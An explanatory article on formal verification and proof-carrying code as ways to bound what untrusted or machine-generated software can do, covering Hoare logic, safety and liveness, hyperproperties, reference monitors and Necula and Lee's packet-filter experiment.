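# Formal verification as a bound on untrusted and self-generated software

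## What does it mean to prove a program safe?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to show that a model of a program meets a stated requirement on every run the model allows. The idea is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces it from Alan Turing's 1949 paper on checking a large routine, through Robert Floyd's work of 1967, to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which gave the field much of its notation.

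Programmers first used formal verification to prove things about their own code. The problem is harder when the people who run a program did not write it and have no reason to trust whoever did. For example, a browser runs scripts from any site its user visits, an operating system loads a driver from an outside firm, or a language model writes a program that starts seconds later, before any person has read it. The host is the system that runs the code. The untrusted producer is the person, organization or program that supplied the code, and it may be mistaken or hostile. The host's owner wants a limit on what the code can do that holds on every run, including the runs a hostile producer planned.

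To prove anything about such a limit, someone must first write it as a specification, a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must or must not do. The implementation is the program text that will actually run. A proof is a finite series of steps, each following a fixed rule, that ends with the statement that the implementation meets the specification. The proof checker is a small program that checks these steps and accepts or rejects the proof. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the systems in which people now write most such proofs, each have one at their core. The trusted computing base consists of the checker and everything else that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. It usually includes the processor, and often the compiler that turns the program text into machine instructions.

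### Why testing is not enough

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the specification requires. Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming*, showed how little ground this covers with the example of a machine at his university, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs of factors. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, a complete test of that one circuit would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test samples a negligible share of the cases, so testing can reveal bugs and can never show that none remain. Dijkstra's working paper *Structured programming*, from August 1969, already drew the consequence that a proof of correctness should depend on the program text alone. (The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes the exception: where the inputs are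 few enough to try them all, trying them all is a proof.)

The problem grows with program size. Dijkstra estimated that a program with N components, each correct with probability p, has about a p^N chance of being correct as a whole. For a thousand components at 99.9 percent each, the chance is roughly 37 percent.

In *Retrospective*, written forty years after his 1969 paper, Hoare (2009) called it his basic mistake to have set up proof in opposition to testing. Tests had served the industry far better than he expected. He explained this by saying that they "test the programmer, not the program", because people who keep failing them leave the profession. That explanation assumes a programmer who is trying to write correct code and has a career to lose. A hostile producer can write code that behaves well on every input a tester is likely to try, so passing tests is much weaker evidence for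 that code than for a colleague's. Hoare thought that attackers exploit flaws which no reasonable test strategy could remove, and that only automatic analysis of the program text can find them.

### The account example

Hoare wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. Suppose an account holds 100 and must never go below 0, and a routine takes a payment out of it:

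`balance := balance − amount`

The postcondition is `balance ≥ 0`. For this to hold of `balance` after the assignment, it must hold of `balance − amount` before it, so we work backwards and replace `balance` with `balance − amount` in the postcondition. This gives `balance − amount ≥ 0`, which means `amount ≤ 100` when the account holds 100. For a payment of 120, the condition becomes −20 ≥ 0, which is false, so the proof fails without anyone having run the routine.

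Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, named the result of this calculation the weakest precondition, written wp(S, R). It is true in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. A stronger condition, such as `amount ≤ 50`, would also protect the account, but it would needlessly reject payments of 51 to 100.

The routine can carry the condition as a test of its own:

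`if amount ≤ balance then balance := balance − amount else do nothing`

Now there is one proof obligation, a logical statement that must be proved before the host accepts the code: if the balance is at least 0 before the routine runs, it is at least 0 afterwards, whatever the amount. If the test succeeds, then `amount ≤ balance`, so `balance − amount ≥ 0`. If it fails, the balance does not change. Hoare's rule for loops extends this to repeated payments, because a condition that each pass preserves still holds after any number of passes. The proof therefore covers every sequence of payments that the model allows.

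Suppose, though, that the bank also charges a fee of 3 on each payment, which other software deducts and the model omits. A payment of 99 passes the test and leaves a balance of 1 in the model, but the real account ends at −2. The checker was right to accept the proof, since every step is valid, but the theorem is about a program without a fee.

The repair is to add the second deduction to the model and work backwards through both. The balance must be at least 3 before the fee is deducted, so `balance − amount` must be at least 3 before the payment is deducted. For this account, that means `amount + 3 ≤ 100`. The largest safe payment is therefore 97, but the old proof also allowed 98, 99 and 100.

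### What the proof does not cover

The fee was a fault in the model, but the specification can also be wrong. A payment of −50 satisfies `amount ≤ balance` and raises the balance from 100 to 150. The proof still holds because the balance never went below 0, and the specification has no rule against creating money. Hoare listed this among the permanent limits of the method, since verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself.

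A proof can also depend on how the machine does arithmetic, which Hoare dealt with before he dealt with programs. On a machine that can represent only the numbers 0 to 3, the sum 3 + 1 may have no result, stay at the maximum of 3, or wrap round to 0, depending on the design. Hoare's basic axioms hold for nonnegative numbers under all three designs, but a proof that needs more than those axioms must include an assumption about the design. Suppose the account balance is stored as an unsigned eight-bit number, so that values run from 0 to 255 and wrap round. Then 100 − 120 comes out as 236. The tests `amount ≤ balance` and `balance − amount ≥ 0` are equivalent in ordinary mathematics, but on this machine the second is always true, so a routine that used it would approve every payment.

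Proving P{Q}R also does not show that the program finishes. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, and it is proved for all nonnegative numbers, including zero. When y is 0, the loop runs forever, but the theorem still holds because it describes only the results of runs that end. Dijkstra's weakest precondition requires termination as well. Whether a host needs that stronger guarantee depends on the kind of property it must enforce, since an endless loop cannot overdraw an account but can keep the machine from doing other work.

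A proof about program text also depends on the compiler and the hardware. Hoare noted in 1969 that such a proof applies to a running program only if the language implementation obeys the axioms used in the proof. He suggested proving the compiler and the circuits correct too, so that only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the program. Each such proof removes a component from the trusted computing base, but some components always remain, and they are the first place to look when a verified system fails.

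### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no tool can take any program and decide, always correctly and in finite time, whether it is safe. His theorem concerns the sets of numbers that programs can list. If some of those sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide, from the program alone, whether the set it lists has the property. For example, a payment program that prints each new balance lists such a set (with negative balances suitably coded), and "contains no balance below 0" is such a property.

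Suppose a tool could correctly determine whether any program breaks the limit. For any program M, we could build a new program that first runs M, with no access to the account, and then subtracts 120 from a balance of 100. The new program breaks the limit if M finishes and is harmless if M runs forever. The tool's result for the new program would therefore show whether M finishes. Turing showed that no program can determine this for every M, so the tool cannot exist.

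The theorem rules out a method that is right about every program. Rice noted in the same passage that there would still be "special methods for particular functions", and one such method works for the guarded payment routine above. A host's owner can tolerate a checker that rejects some safe programs, but not one that accepts unsafe programs. A sound checker meets this need because it never accepts a program that violates the specification, though it may reject some that are safe. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) bases its subject on the idea that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate, but can still cover all possible executions with the right approximations.

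A simple checker would wrongly reject a program that subtracts 120 from the account only if it finds positive whole numbers x and y with x·x = 2·y·y. No such numbers exist, because the square root of 2 is irrational, so the subtraction never happens. A checker that can't prove this rejects the program because the subtraction would overdraw the account. (On an eight-bit machine the rejection would be correct, because when x and y are both 16, each side wraps round to 0 and the subtraction runs.) Honest producers must then rewrite code that was already safe. A checker that rejected every program would be sound but useless, so most of the engineering goes into keeping false rejections rare.

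### Finding a proof and checking one

The host can also let the producer search for a proof, then check it. The checker only has to confirm that each line of a finite text follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Rice's theorem does not apply to this task, which is different from deciding whether a program is safe.

Hoare's division program shows how much easier it is to check a proof than to find one. Its proof has twelve lines, each justified by an axiom, a small lemma, or a rule applied to one or two earlier lines, and a reader can confirm them one at a time without understanding division. A reader could not easily come up with the condition the proof depends on, x = r + y·q, which stays true on every pass through the loop as the remainder r shrinks and the quotient q grows. Dijkstra thought that handling branches was close to routine, but that a loop required what he called the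 invention of such a condition. In large systems, the search has taken a great deal of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4, a verified operating system kernel, which as of 2009 had 8,700 lines of C and needed 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof and 20 person-years of work.

Necula and Lee (1996) based a mechanism on this difference in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* and named it proof-carrying code. The host publishes its safety policy, and the producer delivers a binary with a formal proof that the binary obeys the policy. The host doesn't need to trust the producer, but it must set the specification itself and check that the proof covers that specification and the exact code it will run.

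Kleppmann expects language models to take over the search for proofs. A model that produces nonsense does little harm, since the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model tries again. He also expects the difficulty to move to the specification. The account example supports this, because a correct checker would still let through the missing fee and the payment of −50, however easy proofs become to produce. The checker will also still reject some safe programs, whoever searches for the proofs. If every safe program had a proof that the checker accepts, a host could search all possible proofs while running the program on all possible inputs, and would eventually find either a proof or a violation. That would be the general method that Rice showed to be impossible.

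### Three places for a proof

So far the proof has been about the program. The producer or the host shows, before the code runs, that the payment routine respects the limit for every amount. The running code then needs no supervision for that property. But each program needs its own proof, which has to be redone or at least rechecked whenever the code changes. This is awkward if another program rewrites the code every few minutes.

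The proof can instead be about the sandbox in which the program runs, an environment that limits what the program can read, write or call. Suppose the balance lies outside the memory the producer's code can write, and the code can move money only by calling the guarded routine, which the host's owner wrote and verified. One proof about the sandbox and one about the routine then cover every program run inside it, including programs too tangled to analyse. The guarantee is correspondingly coarse, since code that cannot overdraw the account can still pay the wrong person.

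The proof can instead be about each action, at the moment the program tries to take it. This suits an AI agent, a system that acts by choosing calls to tools such as a payment service, and which may have no program text worth analysing. The host holds each payment until it has a proof of `amount + 3 ≤ balance` with the actual numbers filled in. For one payment, this only requires comparing two numbers, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. The check works only if every payment passes through it and the formula matches what the payment really does. Timing also matters, because if two payments of 60 arrive together and the host checks both against the balance of 100 before deducting either, both pass and the account ends at −26 after fees.

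## Which properties can be guaranteed?

The bank in the last section wanted a balance that never goes below 0. It might also want every payment request to get a reply, or the balance to stay secret from a program that pays bills. These requirements belong to different mathematical classes, and a requirement's class determines how to prove it and whether a host can enforce it while the program runs.

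### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a program's run as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its final state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

A safety property forbids some bad event. An everyday example is the rule that a lift's doors never open between floors. Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. If σ is a run and σᵢ is its first i states, this reads:

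`for every σ not in P there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ is not in P`

The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it.

A liveness property requires some good event. If someone calls the lift, it must eventually arrive. However long the person has waited, the lift may still come, so no finite observation can show a violation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation that puts the whole run in P:

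`for every finite α there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P`

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For Hoare's division program, the safety property is "if it finishes, the answer is right" and the liveness property is "it finishes". Dividing by zero makes the program run forever, which violates only the liveness property. The two kinds of property need different proofs. To prove safety, we look for a condition that every step preserves, and to prove liveness, we look for a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the remainder in the division loop when the divisor is positive.

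Adding a deadline turns a liveness property, such as "the lift eventually arrives", into a safety property. "The lift arrives within two minutes" is a safety property because any violation can be observed once two minutes have passed. Most system owners probably want a deadline anyway, since "eventually" sets no limit on the wait.

### Properties that compare runs

Suppose an exam board requires that a candidate's name make no difference to the mark. One marked script isn't enough to establish a violation, because that depends on what mark the same script would have earned under another name.

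*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave requirements of this kind their name. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of those sets. A system satisfies an ordinary property if each of its runs satisfies it individually.

The main case is noninterference, which means that secret inputs do not affect what an observer without access to them can see. The original version, by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, requires that for every run of the system there is another run with no secret inputs and the same public events.

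The guarded payment routine violates noninterference if we treat the balance as secret and let the calling program see whether each payment succeeds. If we ignore the fee and the balance is between 0 and 255, a hostile program can reveal the exact balance to its author by requesting payments of 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, in that order. With a balance of 100, the payments of 64, 32 and 4 succeed and the others fail. The successful payments add up to the original balance, so they also empty the account. The balance never goes below 0, so the safety property holds throughout.

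A proof about two copies of the program can detect this leak, which an ordinary proof about one run can't. We rename every variable in the second copy, start both copies with the same public values and different secrets, and try to prove that they finish with the same public values. For the payment routine, the two copies would have to agree on whether `amount ≤ balance`. They disagree when the amount is 128 and the balances are 100 and 130, so the proof fails. Clarkson and Schneider showed that this method extends to any hyperproperty whose violations always show in some fixed number k of finite runs. The extended method proves a safety property of k copies running side by side.

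The example also shows that strict noninterference is often too strong a requirement. A payment routine that revealed nothing about the balance could never refuse a payment for lack of funds. A usable policy has to state which facts may leak, and the eight requests show how quickly leaks of one bit per request accumulate.

### What a monitor can enforce

A host may prefer to watch the program instead of proving anything about it. The component that does this is a reference monitor, which sees every security-relevant action before it happens and can stop it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies such a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps of the current run and its only response is to halt the program. His argument goes as follows:

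1. The monitor has no information about other possible runs, so it can only apply a test that each run passes or fails by itself. This already excludes noninterference.
2. It has no information about the future, and the program might stop after any step. If the run so far fails the test, the monitor must halt it, even if the next step would have put things right. The policy must therefore reject every continuation of a run that has failed.
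3. The monitor has to act after finitely many steps, so every forbidden run must have a finite beginning that already fails.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce nothing else.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. The first read moves it to "file read", where it halts the program if it tries to send a message. In another example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because a seller who does nothing never takes a forbidden step.

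A monitor that works by halting the program also cannot enforce some safety properties. "No user waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program halts, so halting cannot prevent a violation. If the policy counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no steps, though the waiting user still gets no printout. Even when halting can prevent a violation, the program must not be able to alter the monitor's state or act without the monitor detecting it.

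A proof made before the program runs covers all possible runs at once, so it avoids these limits and can also establish liveness and noninterference.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Real monitors often do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress an action the program attempts or insert an action on its behalf. The paper models such a monitor mathematically as an edit automaton, and requires that the automaton's output always obey the policy and that a run which already obeys the policy pass through unchanged.

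The extra power comes from holding actions back. In the seller example, suppose a run is valid only if a delivery follows every payment. When the seller's program tries to take the money, the monitor suppresses the action but lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through. If the program then delivers, the monitor releases both actions in order. If it never delivers, the customer is never charged. A halting monitor can't enforce this policy because it is not a safety property. A run with a payment and no delivery is invalid now but may become valid later.

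Ligatti and colleagues proved that the method works for a class they named renewal properties, provided that doing nothing is valid and a program can decide whether any finite run is valid. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The monitor can release what it has held at each valid beginning. The class contains every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

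It leaves out some ordinary requirements, such as that a program must eventually close every file it opens. Suppose a program opens files 1 and 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, and continues like this forever. The program eventually closes every file, but after the first step at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release anything.

Holding back an action also fails when the action has to reach the outside world to have its effect. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide that the email should never have been sent. This seems to be the more serious limit for AI agents, since much of their work is sending email, buying things and calling other companies' services. An edit automaton also still observes only one run, so it can't enforce noninterference either.

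### How much does each guarantee rule out?

The guarantees that verification projects offer can be roughly ordered by how much of a system's behaviour they describe. Suppose a bank runs a hostile budgeting program and lets it call the payment routine.

| Guarantee | What it means | What the hostile program can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads and writes only its own memory. | Call any service it can reach, for example to delete files or send data out. |
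| Confinement to an interface | It affects the rest of the system only through a fixed list of calls. | Misuse the calls on the list, for example by paying the wrong person. |
| Absence of run-time errors | The code never crashes, divides by zero or overflows. | Steal without crashing. If the guarantee covers the bank's routine, exploit faults in its logic. |
| Functional correctness | The payment routine behaves only as its specification allows. | Use whatever the specification allows, such as the payment of −50 that creates money. |
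| Integrity | Data changes only where the policy gives the program authority to change it. | Read and leak data, and ruin whatever it has authority to change. |
| Confidentiality | Secrets make no difference to what an unauthorized observer sees. | Ruin data it may write, refuse to work, or leak through effects that the model omits, such as timing. |
| Bounded execution time | Each request finishes within a fixed time. | Give wrong answers punctually, or send so many requests that others have to wait. |

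Some of the guarantees imply others, but they do not form a single chain. Functional correctness usually implies the absence of run-time errors, since few specifications allow a crash. A bound on execution time does not imply confidentiality, and no other guarantee implies such a bound. Integrity and confidentiality may need separate proofs even after a team has proved functional correctness, as they did for the seL4 kernel.

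### Why refinement can reveal a secret

Large verification projects usually start from an abstract program and prove that the detailed one refines it, which means that every behaviour of the detailed program is also a behaviour of the abstract one. The abstract program often leaves choices open, and the implementer settles them. Here `h` is a secret bit, chosen out of the observer's sight, and the observer sees only `output`:

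`h := 0 or 1`
`output := 0 or 1`

The implementer keeps the first line and replaces the second with `output := h`. As (h, output) pairs, the possible runs of the abstract program are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), while those of the detailed program are only (0,0) and (1,1). The abstract program already allowed both, so the detailed program is a correct refinement even though it outputs the secret h.

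Refinement can't break a safety property in this way. If none of the four abstract runs contains a bad event, then no subset of them does. Secrecy can be broken because it requires certain runs to remain possible. In the abstract program, an observer who sees a 1 learns nothing about the secret, because (0,1) and (1,1) are both possible. The refinement removes (0,1), so a 1 reveals that the secret is 1. A hostile producer could deliver this implementation with a valid proof of refinement.

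One remedy is to prove a stronger form of secrecy about the abstract program. Clarkson and Schneider showed that refinement preserves a hyperproperty if, whenever a set of runs satisfies it, every subset does too. Observational determinism meets this condition. It requires that any two runs that look the same to the observer at the start continue to look the same. The abstract program above violates observational determinism because its output can be 0 or 1 from the same public start. Its author would have to fix the output, say at 0, to make the proof possible. The drawback is that observational determinism forbids any open choice that the observer can see, even a harmless one such as the order in which a scheduler runs two tasks.

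The other remedy is to change what counts as a refinement. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* requires that an implementation give an attacker no more access to hidden information than its specification does. Morgan's *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (2009) explains the test. The shadow is the set of values that the secret could still have after a run, given everything the attacker has seen. For every final state and shadow that the implementation can produce, the specification must be able to produce the same final state with the same shadow or a subset of it. The abstract program always leaves the shadow {0, 1}, but its refinement leaves {0} or {1}, so the refinement fails the test.

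Morgan's attacker can pause the program after each step and remembers every visible value. So a program that sets `output` to the secret `h` and then overwrites it with 0 has still leaked `h`. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) brought Morgan's solution into an Isabelle framework for modelling insiders and infrastructure.

### Requirements that resist formal statement

A requirement that can be stated formally but is awkward to check can sometimes be replaced by a stricter one. "The mean response time over all runs is at most one second" is a hyperproperty, but Clarkson and Schneider point out that a limit on the longest response in each run would be a safety property. If no response takes more than a second, the mean can't exceed a second either, so the stricter limit guarantees the original requirement. But it also rejects a service that answers 999 requests in a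 tenth of a second each and one in five seconds, even though the mean is about 0.1 seconds. Schneider's ban on sending after reading, used as a substitute for confidentiality, likewise stops harmless programs, such as one that reads a settings file and then sends a fixed greeting.

For the response times, we can prove that the substitute implies the original because both are formal statements. "Cause no harm" has no formal statement, so nobody can prove that a substitute implies it. Schneider writes that people instead derive consequences from the formal version, try it on scenarios or build a prototype, and look for results that clash with what they wanted. Like testing, this can find mistakes but can't show that none remain. Even the modest ban on sending requires a list of every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some might be buried deep in the system.

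A bank might replace "cause no harm" with the rule that the balance stays at or above 0 and money goes only to approved payees. This rule doesn't cover harms its author didn't think of, such as paying an approved plumber twice. It also doesn't cover harm by omission, since a program that does nothing satisfies it even if the customer's rent goes unpaid. Adding "pay the rent by the first of the month" would prevent only that omission.

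Another difficulty with "do what the user meant" is that a recorded run of the program doesn't include what the user meant. Suppose two customers type "pay Sam the usual", and both have the same two Sams among their payees and the same payment history. One means Sam the landlord and the other means Sam the piano teacher. If the program pays the landlord both times, the two recorded runs are identical but only one is right, so no test on those runs can tell which.

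The bank can show the customer the payee and the amount, ask for confirmation, and record the response. A monitor can then enforce the safety property "every payment matches a confirmed request." This protects customers only if they read the screen before pressing "confirm" and notice if it shows the wrong person named Sam.

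## How does proof-carrying code work?

An operating system sometimes has to run untrusted code inside its own kernel, where one bad memory write can crash the machine. Necula and Lee tested proof-carrying code on packet filters. Each program that shares a computer's network connection can supply a filter, a short routine that examines every incoming packet and decides whether to pass it to that program. Safety checks inside the filter slow the processing of every packet. Proof-carrying code replaces them with a single check before the filter first runs.

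The host's owner publishes a safety policy with three parts. The precondition lists what the host guarantees when it calls the code, such as which memory the code may read. The proof rules are the axioms of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use. The obligation generator is a program that turns a piece of machine code into a proof obligation. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The producer writes or compiles the machine code and runs the generator on it.
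2. The producer finds a proof of the resulting obligation and attaches it to the code.
3. The host runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received, and the proof checker tests whether the attached proof establishes that obligation.
4. If it does, the host loads the code and runs it as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the producer can do the slow part, constructing the proof, once, in advance, and with a person's help if necessary.

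A proof of the obligation still has to show that the code is safe on a real processor. Necula and Lee used a DEC Alpha, and they defined an imaginary version of it that tests every memory access against the policy and gets stuck at a forbidden one. They proved that if the obligation is provable and the code starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, the imaginary machine never gets stuck. The real Alpha makes no such tests, but a program that never fails a test behaves identically on both machines, so the proof makes the tests unnecessary.

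### A packet filter worked through

In the 1996 policy, the host puts the packet's address in register r1 and its length in bytes in r2, and expects the filter's answer in r0. The filter may read the packet, and it may also write to 16 bytes of scratch memory, which this example doesn't need. An Ethernet packet has at least 64 bytes, and the code reads memory in words of 8 bytes that start at a multiple of 8. The relevant part of the precondition is therefore:

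`r2 ≥ 64`
`for every i: if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then readable(r1 + i)`

Suppose the producer wants all Internet Protocol (IP) packets. Counting from 0, bytes 12 and 13 of a packet give its type, and in an IP packet they hold 8 and 0. The filter has to load the whole word from byte 8 to byte 15 and then isolate those two bytes. In ordinary notation instead of assembly language, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", it looks like this:

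```
1  r4 := word at address r1 + 8
2  r4 := r4 shifted right by 32 bits
3  r4 := r4 AND 65535
4  r4 := r4 − 8
5  r0 := 1
6  if r4 = 0, skip the next line
7  r0 := 0
8  return
```

The generator works backwards from the last line, as in the account example. In the table, Q is the condition that must hold after an instruction, and the right-hand column gives the condition that must hold before it.

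| Instruction | Condition before it |
|---|---|
| `x := y + n` | Q with `y + n` in place of `x` |
| `x := word at y + n` | `readable(y + n)`, and Q with that word in place of `x` |
| `word at y + n := x` | `writable(y + n)`, and Q with the updated memory |
| `if x = 0, skip k lines` | If `x = 0`, the condition at the line skipped to; if not, Q |
| `return` | The postcondition |

The packet-filter policy makes no demand on the final state, so the condition at `return` is simply "true". Lines 2 to 7 never touch memory. Substituting into "true" changes nothing, and both ways out of line 6 lead to "true", so nothing remains to prove at line 2. Line 1 reads memory and adds a condition. The whole obligation is:

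`for all register values and memory contents: if the precondition holds, then readable(r1 + 8)`

The proof takes four steps:

1. The precondition gives r2 ≥ 64.
2. Since 8 < 64, it follows that 8 < r2.
3. 8 is at least 0 and a multiple of 8.
4. With i = 8, the second line of the precondition gives readable(r1 + 8).

A programmer might write `r1 + 12` in line 1, because the type field starts at byte 12. The host's generator would then produce `readable(r1 + 12)`, and step 3 would fail because 12 is not a multiple of 8. If line 1 had `r1 + 64`, step 2 would fail, because r2 may be exactly 64.

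Suppose an attacker intercepts the original filter and changes 65535 to 0 in line 3. The obligation stays the same, so the old proof is still valid and the host accepts the code. But r4 is now always 0 before line 4 and never 0 after it, so the filter rejects every packet. Necula and Lee call their binaries tamper-proof in the sense that the host either detects a change or is unharmed by it. This does not protect the producer, because the policy covers only the host's memory.

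A filter that looks for a TCP port, the number that directs a packet to a particular program, is harder to prove safe. The port's position depends on the length of the IP header, which the packet gives in a four-bit field. The position can be anywhere from byte 16 to byte 76, but the precondition guarantees only 64 bytes. The filter must therefore compare the position with r2 before it reads, just as the payment routine compared the amount with the balance. The rule for branches lets the proof assume the result of that comparison. The filter's author would want the comparison anyway, and because of the proof, the host doesn't need to add a second one.

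The formal precondition is also slightly looser than the informal rule that a filter may read only the packet and the scratch memory. In a 65-byte packet, i = 64 satisfies the precondition, and the word at that position runs from byte 64 to byte 71. A filter with a valid proof can therefore read seven bytes past the end of the packet. This is harmless if the host leaves padding there, but someone who had read only the informal rule would not know that the host needed to.

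### Finer rules than memory protection

Some policies depend on what the memory contains. In another example from the 1996 paper, a kernel keeps a table in which each process has a tag and a data word. The process may install code that reads its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. With the entry's address in r0, the precondition includes:

`if (word at r0) ≠ 0, then writable(r0 + 8)`

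The example code adds 1 to the data word after testing the tag. Necula and Lee scrambled it, as an optimizing compiler might, by loading the data before the test and reaching the tag through a different register. Their prover still found the proof automatically. The proof relies on the fact that adding 8 to an address and then subtracting 8 gives the original address. Because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around, their rule for this applies only if the original address fits in a register, which the precondition also guarantees.

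A sandbox that only restricts which region a program may write to cannot enforce this rule. Necula and Lee expected the method to extend to other rules about behaviour, such as requiring a program to release every lock it takes, but they had not yet tried it.

### The 1996 experiment

They wrote four filters by hand in Alpha assembly language and attached proofs to them.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
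|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

ARP is the protocol that computers on a local network use to find each other's hardware addresses. The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The prover, which its developers called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no human help. Sometimes a person had to add a fact about arithmetic, such as that r1 > 0 implies r1 ≥ 0. The checker will reject a proof that uses such a fact unless the host's proof rules also allow it, and allowing a false one would undermine the guarantee for every program.

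Necula and Lee then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University, using a 175 MHz workstation. They compared them with three other ways to run the same filters safely:

- The BSD Packet Filter, the standard method at the time, interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. It was about ten times slower.
- Software fault isolation inserts checks into the machine code before its memory operations. The filters with proofs ran about 25 percent faster.
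- Modula-3 is a programming language whose safe subset rules out bad memory accesses, partly through checks at run time. These filters were slower too, even with an extension that let them read whole words.

Checking the proof takes longer than starting up any of these methods, so a proof-carrying filter saves time overall only after it has processed enough packets. The TCP filter needed 1,200 packets to overtake the BSD Packet Filter, 10,500 to overtake Modula-3 and 28,000 to overtake software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

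The comparison with software fault isolation is the most informative because the researchers inserted the checks into the same hand-written code, although they let those filters read a whole 2,048-byte block regardless of the packet's length. The saving over software fault isolation was small, at about 0.06 microseconds per packet (1.71 milliseconds spread over 28,000 packets). The Modula-3 filters came from an ordinary compiler, so hand-tuning probably explains part of that gap. A host could also narrow the gap with the BSD Packet Filter by compiling filters instead of interpreting them, although the filters would then take longer to start.

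None of the four filters has a loop because the policy allows only forward jumps, which also guarantees that every filter finishes. In a separate test, the researchers proved the safety of a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors, for an IP header. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But it has a loop, and a person had to supply the loop condition, as in Hoare's division program. The researchers named the need to supply such conditions as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

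### Compilers that write the proof

A compiler for a type-safe language already has the loop conditions needed to prove type safety. In such a language, each variable has a type, such as "integer" or "list of integers", and the rules of the language ensure that no program treats an integer as an address. Necula showed how to apply this type information to machine code. His example is a hand-written routine that adds up the numbers in a list for a program written in the language ML. Its loop condition is that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. This condition and the rules for how ML lays out lists in memory are enough to prove that every read in the loop is safe.

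A certifying compiler produces such conditions and the proof along with the machine code. Touchstone (1998) did this for a type-safe subset of C, and Special J (2000) did it for Java. If a bug in the compiler produces unsafe code, no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the program. But the compiler can prove only what follows from the source language's types, which is mostly memory safety. An ordinary type system can't express "release the lock before returning", so a person would have to supply the argument for that.

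Greg Morrisett, David Walker and others took a related approach in 1999 with typed assembly language, in which the assembly code carries type labels. A label might specify that register 3 holds a pointer to a pair of integers whenever the program reaches a certain line. The host checks the labels against fixed typing rules instead of checking a general logical proof. Appel (2001) points out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the host must then trust the typing rules, the type checker and the assembler that produces the final machine code.

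Java brought a simpler form of this idea to a very large number of machines. A Java program reaches the host as bytecode, instructions for an imaginary machine, with type declarations that the host's verifier checks before the program runs. In a later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula treats this as an extreme case of the method, with the type declarations serving as the proof. The KVM, Sun's Java virtual machine for small devices, is closer still to proof-carrying code because it also requires the code to include loop conditions. The 1996 paper had already noted that bytecode types can't express the rule about the tag and the data word. They also can't express that an index stays within an array, so the host must check that while the program runs.

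### Removing the generator from the trusted computing base

The host in the packet-filter example trusts its obligation generator completely. If the generator omitted the condition for line 1, every filter would have a trivial proof, and the checker would correctly accept all of them. Appel reported that the generator for Special J had 23,000 lines of C. It also used typing rules whose soundness proofs existed only on paper and often covered only simplified versions of the real system.

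His foundational version has no generator. It defines in logic what each machine instruction does to the registers and memory. The definition of a load instruction includes the requirement that the address be readable, so a forbidden load has no next state. The definition of safety is then short:

`safe(p): wherever the host loads p and starts it, every state the machine can reach has a next state`

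The producer must prove safe(p) for its own sequence of machine instructions from the axioms of logic and arithmetic. Typing rules can still help, but they are now lemmas that the producer must prove and the host's checker must check. A producer can therefore use a new type system without asking the host to trust it. If the host's owner leaves a processor instruction out of the definition, code that uses it has no next state and counts as unsafe, so the omission may exclude harmless code but can't create a security hole.

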